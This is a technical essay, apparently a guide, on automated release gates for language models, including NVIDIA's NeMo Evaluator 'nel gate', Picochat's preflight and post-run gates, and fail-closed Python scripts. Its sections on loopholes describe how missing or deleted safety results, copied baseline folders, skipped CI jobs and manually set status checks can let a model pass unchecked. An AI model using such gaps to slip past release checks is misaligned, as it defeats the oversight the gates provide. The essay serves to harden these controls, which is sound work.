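### When silence should count as bad news

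In 1981, the economists Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of the argument that optional reporting should work anyway. Suppose five developers have tested how often their models refuse harmful requests, and the scores are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. Buyers know the five scores but not which model has which. Each developer can publish its score or stay silent, but can't lie.

| Scores still unpublished | What buyers expect of a silent model | Who gains by publishing |
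|---|---|---|
| 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70 | 90 and 80 |
| 70, 60, 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 60, 50 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | Nobody |

If no developer publishes its score, buyers assume each one has the average, 70, so the two best developers do better by publishing. That lowers the average of the rest, so the next-best developer publishes, and so on until only the worst stays silent and buyers can work out its score. Economists call this process unravelling. If unravelling happened with model cards, no section would need to be compulsory.

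It often fails because buyers don't know whether a silent developer has a result to hide. Suppose there are ten developers, two with each score, and only one of each pair has run the test. The tested developers with 90, 80 and 70 publish. Seven remain silent: five who never tested, whose models average 70, and the two who tested and got 60 and 50. The average silent model then scores

$$\frac{5 \times 70 + 60 + 50}{7} \approx 66.$$

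The developer with 60 would now lose by publishing, so unravelling stops. The two bad results stay hidden among the tests that nobody ran.

Readers may also fail to infer bad news from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory experiment. One player saw a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. Players who saw low numbers tended to stay silent, but the guessers didn't lower their guesses enough to account for this. Model cards make the inference harder, because readers first have to notice what is missing. In the 100 cards that Mamirov and colleagues read, information about usage alone appeared under 97 different headings.

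A fail-closed gate doesn't require anyone to infer what a missing score means. With a pass mark of 70, it would refuse all seven models in the example with no reported score, including three untested ones that would have passed. The developers of those three can pass the gate by running the test, but the two developers with bad results need a better model.

*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports an audit of public documents for 14 image and video generators. Several popular generators had no model card, and among those that did, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child sexual abuse material. The paper rightly cautions that missing documentation doesn't prove missing safeguards, but a release gate can still block an undocumented model until someone supplies evidence of its safeguards.

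### Do people act on warnings they can ignore?

A softer alternative is to let the model through with a warning about the missing section. Google has tried both approaches with software that searches code for likely bugs, and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes the results. In an early attempt, warnings went to a separate dashboard that developers had to remember to visit, and few did. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%.

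Google later stopped showing warnings in its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Each check either stops the build or isn't shown. Engineers enable a blocking check only if it has practically no false alarms and the problems it finds are easy to fix, and they clean up existing violations first. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of the problems flagged by the compiler real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in use. Developers apparently take the same kind of problem less seriously once the code works.

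Some non-blocking warnings did get results, however. Google also shows them during code review, when a colleague reads the change before it goes in. Reviewers clicked a "Please fix" button on these warnings more than 5,000 times a day. So a non-blocking warning can work if it appears while the author is still changing the code and someone else is asking for a fix. A note on a model card usually appears after the work is finished, and often no one is waiting for an answer.

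Google's experience supports blocking a release when a required result is missing, because software can check whether a file is there with almost no false alarms. Noisy measures of tone or style are less suited to automatic blocking. Their results could go to a reviewer who has to respond before release.

### Compulsory sections and empty text

The usual objection to compulsory sections is that people will fill them with anything. This happens easily. Nearly all of the 97,940 inventories that Erfan and colleagues examined had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The tool may have inserted some of the placeholders, but a gate that only checked for text would have accepted them all. Language models make filler even easier to produce, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) presents a system that drafts entire cards.

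Surgical checklists have had a similar problem. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist. Ontario then required hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compares 101 hospitals before and after adoption. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain. Some hospitals may have filled in the checklist without changing how they worked, though Ontario's death rate was also low to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

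Even a required section can stay empty when enforcement is weak. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 41% of 4,209 trials met the deadline and 64% had reported at all. The regulator could impose fines but had not done so. A gate avoids this weakness because the penalty is automatic and comes before release.

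The best defence against filler is to require measurements instead of prose. In the 2022 data, only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and training tools had written about 85% of those automatically. The automatic sections took authors almost no effort and could include a real emissions figure. A pipeline can likewise copy safety scores straight from the test run into the report. Where prose is unavoidable, requiring a statement at least makes someone responsible for it. California's law, for instance, penalises materially false statements about compliance.

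### What software can check

A gate can confirm that a results file exists, is readable and contains numbers in the expected range. It can compare the file's record of the tested model with a hash of the candidate (a short fingerprint computed from the model's files) to prevent anyone from submitting the parent model's results by mistake. It can also count the test items, check that they are the agreed version and apply the pass mark.

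Software can roughly judge how detailed written documentation is. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models label each part of a model's documentation as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and used the majority label. Checking 50 models cost less than $3. This method would catch many placeholders, but a fluent paragraph about a test that never took place might still pass as detailed.

Relevance is much harder to check than completeness. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reports on model tests, notes that accurate content can pass validation even when it omits more central information. It also warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing. For example, a customer-service model's safety report could be complete and correctly signed but include only English prompts, 500 of them, when half the model's users write in Spanish. Someone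 who knows the users has to notice this and add Spanish prompts to the required list.

A single results file doesn't show how many times a team ran a safety test. The team could run it five times with slightly different settings and submit the best result. If the gate runs the test itself and logs every attempt, the team can't choose among the results, but it can still run a similar test privately and adjust the model until it passes.

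## NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator and other pipeline tools: what happens when a check never ran

NeMo Evaluator is NVIDIA's open-source software for testing language models. It runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and its `nel gate` command turns the results into a release decision. Chlebus (2026), an NVIDIA engineer, describes the command in the conference slides *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation* as a way to answer "can we ship this" for a whole suite of benchmarks. The software was still a preview in April 2026.

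Several of NVIDIA's examples concern quantised models, copies that store each parameter less precisely to save memory. The same rules work for a fine-tuned candidate, which might get better at writing code but worse at following instructions.

### How the gate reaches a verdict

The command takes a policy file and two folders of results, one for the incumbent, which NVIDIA calls the baseline, and one for the candidate. For each benchmark, a folder contains a summary file with the benchmark's name and overall scores, and `results.jsonl`, which has the result for each question. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* requires every record in `results.jsonl` to have a question number and a score, usually 0 or 1. The question numbers must match between the two models because the gate uses them to pair the results. If a model answered a question several times, the software first averages those scores.

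The policy gives each benchmark a tier, a metric and a tolerance. Critical and supporting benchmarks can both block a release, though a supporting benchmark usually has a larger tolerance. Advisory benchmarks appear in the report but never affect the verdict. According to NVIDIA's guide to the command, the gate then works in five steps:

1. It finds the summary files in both folders and matches them by benchmark name.
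2. It checks that every required benchmark is present for both models.
3. It computes the candidate's average gain or loss over the paired questions, with a 95% confidence interval.
4. It compares the loss with the tolerance and gives the benchmark a status.
5. It combines the statuses into one verdict.

| Status | When the gate assigns it | Verdict, if the benchmark is critical or supporting |
|---|---|---|
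| PASS | The loss is within the tolerance | GO, if all the others pass too |
| BREACH | The loss exceeds the tolerance | NO-GO |
| MISSING | The policy names the benchmark, but the results lack it | NO-GO |
| INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE | There are fewer than ten paired questions, or no `results.jsonl` | INCONCLUSIVE, unless another benchmark causes a NO-GO |

When the command finishes, it returns an exit code that other programs can read: 0 for GO, 1 for NO-GO and 2 for INCONCLUSIVE. A release script should promote the candidate only if the code is 0. A script that blocks only on 1 will release a candidate with an inconclusive report, and perhaps also one whose gate crashed with some other code.

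The non-zero codes depend on the `--strict` option, which the guide lists as on by default. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* lists the option as off by default for `nel compare`, a command for examining a single benchmark. A pipeline that runs `nel compare` without `--strict` can therefore print BLOCK and continue.

A missing benchmark and a failed one both produce code 1, so a script can only tell them apart by reading the statuses in the full report.

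### One policy and three reports

The guide's main example is a policy with five benchmarks. MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics contest for school students) are critical, each with a tolerance of 1 percentage point. HumanEval (164 programming problems) is supporting, with a tolerance of 1.5 points. TriviaQA is advisory.

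The table applies this policy to three reports. The first report is complete and uses the changes from NVIDIA's sample output, plus an invented result for AIME. In the second, the AIME job never ran, and in the third, the question-by-question file for GPQA was lost.

| Benchmark | Complete report | AIME never run | GPQA item file lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (critical) | −0.3 points, PASS | PASS | PASS |
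| GPQA (critical) | −0.8 points, PASS | PASS | INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE |
| AIME 2025 (critical) | 0.0 points, PASS | MISSING | PASS |
| HumanEval (supporting) | −0.5 points, PASS | PASS | PASS |
| TriviaQA (advisory) | +1.2 points, PASS | PASS | PASS |
| Verdict | GO | NO-GO | INCONCLUSIVE |
| Exit code | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the third report, GPQA's summary file still contains an overall score for each model. The gate could have subtracted one score from the other, but it does not evaluate a benchmark without the paired results. This is sensible because a release team under pressure would otherwise have little reason to keep the item files, though it means GPQA has to be run again.

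NVIDIA's sample output names this policy file and shows GO, but it has no row for AIME 2025. By the guide's rules, the verdict should be NO-GO. Someone probably wrote the sample by hand or produced it with a shorter policy, so it is weak evidence about how the software behaves. But it shows how easily a reader can miss an absent row when every visible row is a pass.

AIME has a second tolerance for incumbents that score below 20%, which lets the candidate lose at most 2% of the incumbent's score. For an incumbent at 10%, the limit is 0.2 points instead of 1. NVIDIA added this rule because losing 1 point matters much more to a model that scores 10% than to one that scores 80%. But the contest has only 30 problems, so with one attempt at each, a net loss of one problem lowers the score by 3.3 points, which exceeds both limits.

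### Tests the policy doesn't name

The gate can report a benchmark as missing only if the policy names it. It applies the policy's default tier and tolerance to any results it finds for an unlisted benchmark, so those results can block a release, but their absence can't.

Suppose a team runs a safety test that isn't in its policy, and the candidate scores five points lower than the incumbent. With the defaults in NVIDIA's example, this is a BREACH and the verdict is NO-GO. If somebody deletes the test's results from both folders, the verdict becomes GO. Adding the test to the policy prevents this, because deleting the results then produces MISSING.

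None of the guide's sample policies includes a dedicated safety test. NVIDIA's *Built-in Benchmarks* lists 17 built-in tests, and only one, XSTest, has the type "Safety". A team that copies a sample policy could fine-tune away its model's refusals and still get GO, with nothing marked as missing. In the guide, GO is followed by performance testing, compliance and other gates. A team can add a safety test with a few lines in the policy, and the software can also run tests from outside collections.

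Naming a test isn't enough if its tier is advisory, because the candidate can still get GO when the test's job crashes. The guide suggests that tier for experimental or informational benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI treated its hallucination tests in much the same way, using them mostly to track progress.

The policy settings in the guide also have no minimum score. They limit only the change from the incumbent, so a candidate that gives as many harmful answers as the incumbent passes. The benchmark would also pass if the judge failed on both runs and left a score of 0 for every answer, because the difference would be zero.

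Small losses can also add up. If each release loses 0.9 points and then becomes the baseline for the next, five releases lose 4.5 points without any of them breaching the gate's limit. A team can prevent this by keeping an older model as a second baseline.

### Partial, stale and borrowed results

The gate needs only ten paired questions to judge a benchmark. Suppose the candidate fails where the incumbent succeeds on 10% of all questions, and never does better. On ten randomly chosen questions, the chance that it loses none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a candidate that is 10 points worse would pass a test with a 1-point tolerance more than a third of the time.

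The guide sets no minimum for the share of questions that must have a pair, which matters when a run breaks off partway. Suppose the candidate gets stuck on the hardest 100 of 1,000 questions and never finishes them. The incumbent got 60 of those right, and the two models do equally well on the other 900. If the software writes no record for an unfinished question, the gate compares 900 pairs and finds no loss. If the software counts unfinished questions as wrong, the candidate scores 6 points below the incumbent. According to Chlebus, the same model can get different results on the same test partly because some evaluations score truncated or empty answers as 0 and others drop them.

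Retrying unfinished questions can also distort the comparison. In a test of reasoning over long documents, NVIDIA's computing cluster stopped each job after a fixed time, and the next job retried only the unfinished questions. Some questions therefore got two or three attempts while others got one, and two runs of the same model produced different scores. According to the slides, every question should get exactly one clean attempt.

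However, requiring every question to finish can take a lot of time and computation. In another evaluation of 2,158 questions, two got stuck for seven days because the model kept trying to search the web without a search tool. The run wasted 580 hours of processor time. A time limit for each question, with unfinished ones counted as wrong, would keep two stuck questions from delaying a release without letting the candidate skip the hard ones.

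Results can also belong to the wrong model. The required fields in the two result files don't include the model's name, its hash or the date of the run. If someone copied the incumbent's results into the candidate's folder by mistake, every benchmark would show a difference of exactly zero and the gate would return GO. Leftover files pose a similar risk. If a folder contains two sets of results for one benchmark, the gate stops with an error, which the guide attributes to old results. But if the new run crashed before writing anything, the folder contains only the old set, and the guide describes no step that would catch this. A pipeline can reduce both risks by creating an empty folder for each run and recording the candidate's hash in it.

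### Does the confidence interval affect the verdict?

The gate computes a confidence interval, or range of plausible values for the true change, for each benchmark. Under the guide's definitions, even a wide interval has no effect on the verdict. PASS and BREACH depend on the measured change, and INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE applies only when there are fewer than ten pairs or an item file is missing. One passage in the guide suggests otherwise, describing a loss beyond the tolerance on a small sample as insufficient evidence.

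The measured change can differ a good deal from the true one. Take a benchmark with 1,000 questions on which the candidate is truly 2 points worse, and assume that 10% of the questions are discordant. That is about the share that Kübler and colleagues found for optimised models. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured change, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 - 0.02^2}{1000}} \approx 0.01,$$

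or 1 percentage point. To pass a tolerance of 1 point, the candidate has to look at least 1 point better than it is. That requires a lucky error of one standard error or more, which happens about 16% of the time. So roughly one in six candidates with this fault would get a PASS.

The risk depends heavily on benchmark size. The figures below use the same 10% discordant share, 2-point true loss and 1-point tolerance.

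| Questions | Standard error | Chance that the worse candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 164 (HumanEval) | 2.5 points | 34% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | 16% |
| 4,000 | 0.5 points | 2% |
| 12,000 (about the size of MMLU-Pro) | 0.3 points | under 0.1% |

The gate can also refuse a good candidate by chance. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent will score more than 1 point lower on a 1,000-question benchmark about 16% of the time, and so fail. With three critical benchmarks of that size and independent errors, about 40% of equally good candidates would fail at least one.

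The gate could require the whole interval to lie within the tolerance, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. On 1,000 questions, the interval extends about 2 points either side of the measured change, so a candidate would have to score about 1 point higher than the incumbent to pass. Most candidates that are as good as the incumbent would fail. Using more questions would reduce these failures, but for some subjects there aren't enough questions available.

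NVIDIA keeps significance testing in `nel compare`, which applies the exact sign test described earlier and returns INCONCLUSIVE when there is too little data to detect a loss of the chosen size. The guide's typical workflow runs the gate first, then `nel compare` on the benchmarks that failed. This helps developers find out whether a refusal was due to chance, but it misses benchmarks that passed by chance. Running `nel compare` on the small critical benchmarks before promotion would fix that, and it needs no new model runs because the item files already exist.

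Teams should be careful with the guide's table of the smallest losses the test can detect, because one column seems to be mislabeled. The table gives 2.8% for 1,000 discordant questions, but by the usual formula that is the figure for 1,000 questions in total, a tenth of them discordant. The guide also says that HumanEval, with about 16 discordant problems, can reveal only changes of about 22% or more. But 22% of HumanEval's 164 problems is 36, which is more than the number of discordant problems.

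### How absence becomes a pass in code

`nel gate` has an explicit status for a missing benchmark, but many teams write their own release scripts, and a small mistake in one can make a missing result count as a pass. In the Python examples below, the harm rate is the share of answers that a judge labels harmful, and the limit is 1%.

A programmer may supply a default value so that the script doesn't crash when a result is absent:

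```python
harm_rate = results.get("harm_rate", 0)   # gives 0 if the test never ran
if harm_rate <= 0.01:
    promote()
```

If the safety job never ran, this script defaults to a harm rate of zero, the best possible score. The same default would be safe for accuracy, because an accuracy of zero fails any sensible limit. Someone can therefore easily make this mistake by copying a line from an accuracy check to a safety check.

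Other code produces a special value called NaN, short for "not a number", when it averages an empty list:

```python
harm_rate = float("nan")
if harm_rate > 0.01:
    refuse()
else:
    promote()
```

Checking whether NaN is greater or less than a number always returns false, so the script skips `refuse()` and promotes the candidate. If the programmer had written `if harm_rate <= 0.01: promote()` and put `refuse()` in the `else` branch, the same NaN would have blocked the candidate. Requiring a true condition for promotion is a simple protection.

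The third slip concerns a list of checks:

```python
if all(check["passed"] for check in submitted):
    promote()
```

Python's `all` returns true for an empty list, so a release gate that calls it on the test results will promote a candidate even if every test job crashed and no results were recorded. The gate will also promote a candidate with nine passes and no safety result, because `all` checks only the results in the list.

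Some tools guard against these slips. Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents, requires each run to have at least one gate or scorer, according to its *Gates and verdicts* documentation, so the list can't be empty. In eval-toolkit's *Claims and Gates*, a check fails if it looks up a metric that doesn't exist, and the report keeps the error message. Some other errors, such as a misspelled variable name, stop the program so that developers don't mistake a bug in the gate for a fault in the model.

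### Looping over the required list

All three slips have the same remedy. The script should go through the list of required results, which the gate's owner wrote in advance, and look for each one in the report:

```python
LIMITS = {"harm_rate": 0.01, "error_rate": 0.25}   # written by the gate's owner

def decide(results):
    if not LIMITS:
        return "refuse: the policy requires nothing"
    for name, limit in LIMITS.items():
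        value = results.get(name)
        if value is None or not (0 <= value <= 1):
            return f"refuse: no valid result for {name}"
        if value > limit:
            return f"refuse: {name} is too high"
    return "promote"
```

A missing result gives `None`, which is refused. NaN fails the range test, and so does −1, which some programs write when a job fails. If a value is text instead of a number, the function crashes without returning "promote", so the caller has to treat a crash as a refusal. The first test catches an empty policy, which would otherwise pass because `all` returns `True` when there is nothing to check.

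*H-CRSPV*, the paper on release pipelines that named the problem of omission under valid evidence, tests this remedy in a more demanding setting. Its evidence is mainly cryptographic proofs about how a developer made a model file. If a developer merges a base model with two adapters, for example, the release needs proof that the merge did the arithmetic correctly, kept the numbers within range, and rounded and arranged them correctly. A dishonest developer could submit a valid arithmetic proof and leave out the range proof.

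The paper's experiment used 36 releases with something missing and six honest ones. A method that checked only the submitted evidence accepted all 36 incomplete releases, because every proof they contained was valid. The paper's method, which determines the required proofs before examining the submission, rejected all 36 and accepted the six honest releases. Three other methods that checked for completeness did equally well, which suggests that a simple list of required proofs is enough to catch plain omissions without the rest of the paper's method.

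The result doesn't show how often developers leave evidence out, since the researchers created the omissions. It also concerns proofs about files, which are stronger evidence than benchmark scores. But the error in the 36 accepted releases is the same as in the `all` example, where the check covers only what was submitted.

The full method also catches substitutions, which a list of names would miss. It ties each requirement to a specific piece of evidence and rejects valid evidence that belongs to a different object or an earlier release. One piece of evidence can serve two requirements only if rules set in advance permit it. For a benchmark gate, the equivalent is the hash check described earlier, which would catch the copied folder.

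### Missing baselines, missing metrics and skipped jobs

A gate that compares two models also needs a rule for when there is no incumbent. `nel gate` requires results for both models on each listed benchmark, so a team with no earlier model must use another baseline, such as the model it started from.

TensorFlow Extended, Google's software for building machine-learning pipelines, handles this case differently. Its official tutorial, TensorFlow (2021), builds a small example pipeline, and the blogger juooo1117 reproduces similar code with two thresholds. The candidate must score at least 0.6, and it may not score lower than the last approved model by more than a tiny rounding error. According to a comment in the code, the pipeline ignores the second threshold when it finds no earlier approved model, as on a first run.

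This rule is reasonable for a first model, because there is nothing to compare it with and the minimum score still applies. But a lost record looks the same as a first run. The tutorial keeps its records in a database file whose path includes the pipeline's name. If someone renamed the pipeline or deleted the file, the software would find no approved model, and a candidate scoring 0.61 could replace an incumbent scoring 0.95. To fail closed, the pipeline could require a person to declare a first run and treat any other missing baseline as an error.

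MLflow, a widely used tool for tracking and managing models, lets a team set a required value for a metric and a minimum improvement over the baseline. In MLflow's code, the improvement can be absolute or relative. This is stricter than NVIDIA's tolerance, which accepts a small loss, because the candidate must beat the baseline by a stated amount. These definitions cover how to compare two values, but not what should happen when one is missing. A team can find out by removing a required metric from a results file and checking whether validation still succeeds. This test is worth running on any gate, and again after each software update.

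On GitHub, the missing result is often a whole job. Teams use the site to review and merge code changes, and they can require certain automated checks to pass before merging. A skipped job can count as a success, and GitHub's *Status checks* confirms that this applies even to required checks. GitHub's troubleshooting page also lists "neutral" as a successful result. Counting skipped jobs as successes is convenient when a change affects only the documentation and running every test would waste money.

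The rule affects a GitHub recipe in NVIDIA's *CI Regression Gate*. Two of the recipe's three jobs test the incumbent and the candidate, and the third, `regression`, compares the results once both have finished. If the candidate's test crashes, GitHub skips the comparison. A team that had made only `regression` a required check might then be able to merge the change without a comparison, although the page would still show the crashed job as a failure.

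GitHub's remedy is to add `always()` as a condition on the dependent job, so that it runs even if an earlier job fails. In NVIDIA's recipe, the comparison would then start, find no results for the candidate and fail, which would block the merge. Another fix would be to make the two test jobs required as well. The recipe includes neither protection, and a team that copied it would probably discover this only after a crash.

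CircleCI planned to report skipped jobs as successes to match GitHub. CircleCI's *Paused* (2025) says that the company had previously reported them as failures, and that it postponed the change after feedback from users. CircleCI later abandoned the plan and decided to send GitHub no status for skipped jobs.

According to GitHub, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check there, so a developer could mark a release gate as passed without running it. The script that promotes the model can avoid this risk by running the gate itself and acting on its exit code.

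## Picochat: separate blocking stages before and after training

NVIDIA's gate compares finished results, so it can reject a candidate only after a team has trained and tested it. Picochat, the toolkit for small models from the first section, has one gate before training and another after it. Its main route trains a chat model of about 100 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch. The base model first learns to predict text, then is fine-tuned on example conversations to learn to answer. A second route fine-tunes an existing model from Hugging Face. Picochat's *Honest SLM Factory* lists the release gate only under the first route, but the checks are easy to copy.

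### The preflight gate

The first gate, preflight, uses only the data files and the planned settings. It can block a run if a training or test file is missing, if the text contains too few documents or too many near-copies, or if the training plan repeats the same text too often. It also blocks settings that won't work on the chosen hardware. To find leaked test items, Picochat looks for exact and near matches between test prompts and fine-tuning prompts, for shared answers, and for test prompts in the base model's text.

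Two limits apply to the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The target must be at least 20 tokens per parameter, and the run must schedule at least 90% of the target. For Picochat's 1.12-billion-parameter model, the target is 22.4 billion tokens, so the run must schedule at least 20.2 billion. A plan with 8 tokens per parameter would schedule about 9 billion, or 40% of the target. Both limits are needed because a developer could otherwise declare the full target and train for less, or set a low target and meet it.

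The model card for Banaxi-Tech's *test-pico-chinchilla*, a tiny hobby model, calls 20 tokens per parameter the "Chinchilla budget", after a 2022 DeepMind model. This rule is for training from scratch and doesn't apply to fine-tuning. Ten thousand customer-service conversations of 300 tokens each total 3 million tokens, or 0.003 per parameter for a billion-parameter model, which may be enough because the base model has already learned the language. A fine-tuning gate could instead set a minimum number of conversations and a maximum number of passes through them.

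Picochat's *8xH200 1B Runbook* orders its stages from least to most compute. A sanity test first builds the full-size model and runs one pass of the training calculation to see whether it fits in memory. Preflight follows, then a trial of 100 training steps, and finally the full run on eight GPUs. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), a testing checklist from Google, Breck, Cai and colleagues similarly recommend training for a single step on random data, which they found catches many common programming mistakes.

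The 100-step trial would fail the token limits, so it runs under looser rules called the "research" profile. This exception is safe as long as nobody mistakes a passing trial for an approved release. Picochat's Model Registry, a table of past runs, therefore lists each run's profile beside its gate status.

### The post-run gate

After training, Picochat measures separate pass rates on the training conversations, held-out conversations of the same kind, and the actual test questions. A model that does well on the training conversations but poorly on the other two sets has usually learned the format, or memorised the answers, without learning the skill.

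The gate also checks refusals, signs of leaked test data, and whether the model repeats the prompt instead of answering. It checks that the report includes an external benchmark, because the project's own questions may be too narrow. If a team adds a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers, Picochat tests the resulting model rather than the earlier checkpoint, because that is the model the team plans to release.

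Each skill has its own pass mark:

| Skill | Minimum pass rate |
|---|---|
| Identity (what the model is) | 60% |
| Refusal | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 50% |
| Arithmetic | 30% |
| Spelling | 40% |

Picochat calls these marks "tripwires", not "victory claims". A model with 100 million parameters will be bad at arithmetic whatever its developer does, so a high mark would block every run. A score below 30% suggests a problem with the data or the training.

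Low pass marks are much worse at detecting decline. If the incumbent gets 60% in arithmetic and the candidate gets 35%, the candidate passes. Developers following Picochat's *Benchmark Protocol* should compare public results with the previous run, but the post-run gate's list of checks doesn't include that comparison, so a team with an incumbent would have to add it.

The reliability of the refusal mark also depends on the number of refusal questions. The 1B runbook generates 320 test questions. If these are split equally among the five skills, 64 test refusal, and a model whose true refusal rate is 70% would reach 75% by luck about 23% of the time. Picochat's *100M Public Proof Runbook* generates 700 questions, which lowers that chance to about 12% with the same equal split.

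Picochat's refusal rate, even if it were reliable, would be weak evidence of how a model responds to harmful requests. The refusal tests include questions the model lacks the information to answer, which it should decline instead of making something up. Picochat scores responses by checking for required and forbidden phrases, so it can miss a harmful answer that uses unexpected words.

### What "warn" permits

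Picochat's post-run gate returns "approved", "warn" or "blocked", but the documentation doesn't define "warn". It is also unclear whether a missing external benchmark blocks a release. *Deployment* tells developers not to present a model as a product until its run includes at least one external benchmark, but the sample panel on the project's home page shows the required benchmark as "missing" and the overall result as "Warn". The panel is weak evidence because the *Screenshot Capture Guide* describes some of the project's graphics as previews. A team can check this by running the gate without an external benchmark and reading the list of blocking issues.

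In Breck and colleagues' checklist, an automated system "must either bless the model or veto it", with no middle result. A team using Picochat can get the same effect by promoting a model only when the result is "approved".

The team's own release script has to enforce that rule, because Picochat's gate only labels a model as blocked, and the toolkit's server can still load it. The 1B runbook's instruction to the operator is to export a model "only if the release gate is acceptable". According to its page, the registry is "an index, not an approval system", and an approved row is useful only if the evidence exists and the exported model is the same checkpoint.

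### Sorting Picochat's checks

Picochat divides its checks by time, before and after training. Sorting them by kind as well shows where they are thin.

| Kind of check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Files, amount of text, token limits, hardware settings | Preflight status |
| Signal quality | No leaked questions, all five skills in the test, document boundaries | Leakage again, external benchmark present |
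| Safety | None | Refusals |
| Behaviour | None | Practice and held-out fit, the other four skills, repeated prompts |

Without document boundaries, half of an article could end up in the training text and the other half in the validation text. The model would then do better on the second half because it had trained on the first, which would inflate its validation score.

Nearly all the setup and signal-quality checks can run before training because they don't need the candidate model. The only safety checks are the refusal checks, and they partly test something else. They may be enough for Picochat's own purposes, since a small experimental model can do little damage, but they are not enough for a model that talks to customers.

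### A four-stage gate for a customer-service model

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model on 10,000 support conversations and already has a model in use. Its test set has 400 support questions, half of them in Spanish, and 300 harmful requests. The gate has four stages, with training between the second and the third:

```python
REQUIRED = {
    "setup":          ["data_files", "base_model_hash", "settings"],
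    "signal_quality": ["no_leaked_questions", "enough_questions", "judge_works"],
    "safety":         ["harmful_requests", "customer_privacy"],
    "behaviour":      ["accuracy", "spanish_accuracy", "invented_refunds"],
}

def passes(stage):
    states = [run_check(name) for name in REQUIRED[stage]]
    return all(state == "passed" for state in states)

def release():
    if not (passes("setup") and passes("signal_quality")):
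        return "refuse"       # training never starts
    train()
    if passes("safety") and passes("behaviour"):
        return "promote"
    return "refuse"
```

`run_check` runs one test, records the result and returns "passed", "failed" or "not run". Only "passed" lets the candidate through. In the last two stages, a test counts as "not run" unless its results include the candidate's hash and an answer to every question, so a server fault can't cause questions to be skipped unnoticed.

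On its first run, the gate stops at stage two:

| Stage | Finding | State |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Files, base model and settings match the plan | Passed |
| Signal quality | 60 of the 400 questions also appear in the training conversations | Failed |
| Safety | (empty) | Not run |
| Behaviour | (empty) | Not run |

The leak happened because customers often send the same question twice, and one copy went into each set. Training hasn't started, so the team can delete the 60 conversations, keep the other 9,940 and run the gate again the same afternoon.

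Finding the leak after training would have meant more work. Suppose the candidate got 336 of the 400 questions right and the incumbent 304, an apparent gain of 8 percentage points. On the 60 leaked questions, the candidate got 58 right and the incumbent 42, so half of the 32-question gain came from questions the candidate had already seen. The team would then need 60 new questions or another training run.

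### Why the stages come in this order

One reason to check the setup before training is to save money. A script can compare files and settings in seconds, while training takes hours and the later tests need thousands of model answers. If one run in five has a setup fault, and training and testing cost $500, checking first saves an average of $100 per run.

The other reason is that later results depend on earlier ones. A judge that labels every answer safe will give any candidate a harm rate of zero, so the gate first tests the judge on answers with known labels. A broken judge can also fail a good candidate, and developers might then spend a week trying to fix a problem the model doesn't have.

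Setup faults can invalidate every test result at once. Tessl's *agent release gate*, a set of instructions for testing an AI agent service, describes a configuration mistake that made the test program run against the wrong deployment. The mistake sometimes caused a login error, but it could also produce a passing report for a system nobody had meant to test. The team lost a test run to it in August 2026. Checking more answers wouldn't have helped, since they all came from the wrong deployment.

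Safety and behaviour don't depend on each other in this way, so the case for putting safety first is weaker and rests mostly on how people interpret results. Someone who already knows the candidate is far more accurate may be more forgiving of a borderline safety result. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when staff gave good user ratings more weight than testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

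### Why an average won't do

The code joins the stages with `and`, so a candidate has to pass all four. A team might prefer a single average score with a pass mark of, say, 90. Here is how that would treat another candidate for the same job:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Setup checks passed | 100% | 100% |
| Signal-quality checks passed | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 82% |
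| Support questions answered correctly | 76% | 94% |
| Average | 93.5% | 94% |

The candidate passes the threshold and scores higher than the incumbent, but it answers 54 of 300 harmful requests, compared with the incumbent's 6. Its gain in accuracy offset its loss in safety in the overall score, and the two perfect scores at the top made that loss look smaller.

If the safety job crashes and the script averages only the remaining results, the candidate's score rises from 94% to 98% because its worst result is missing.

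Giving safety more weight would catch this candidate, but a large enough gain in accuracy could still offset a loss in safety. If safety counts for 70% of the score and accuracy for 30%, a 7-point gain in accuracy cancels a 3-point loss in refusals. Trading one for the other at a set rate may be sensible for some products. A team that believes so should state the rate in a written policy, because hardly anyone notices it in an average.

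Averages also hide losses inside a single measure. Breck and colleagues describe a model whose overall accuracy rises by 1% while its accuracy for one country falls by 50%. They recommend separate limits for important groups of users, which is why Spanish has its own line in the code. Their checklist for grading how thoroughly a team tests its systems also avoids averaging. *What is your ML Test Score?* sets the final grade at the lowest of four section scores.

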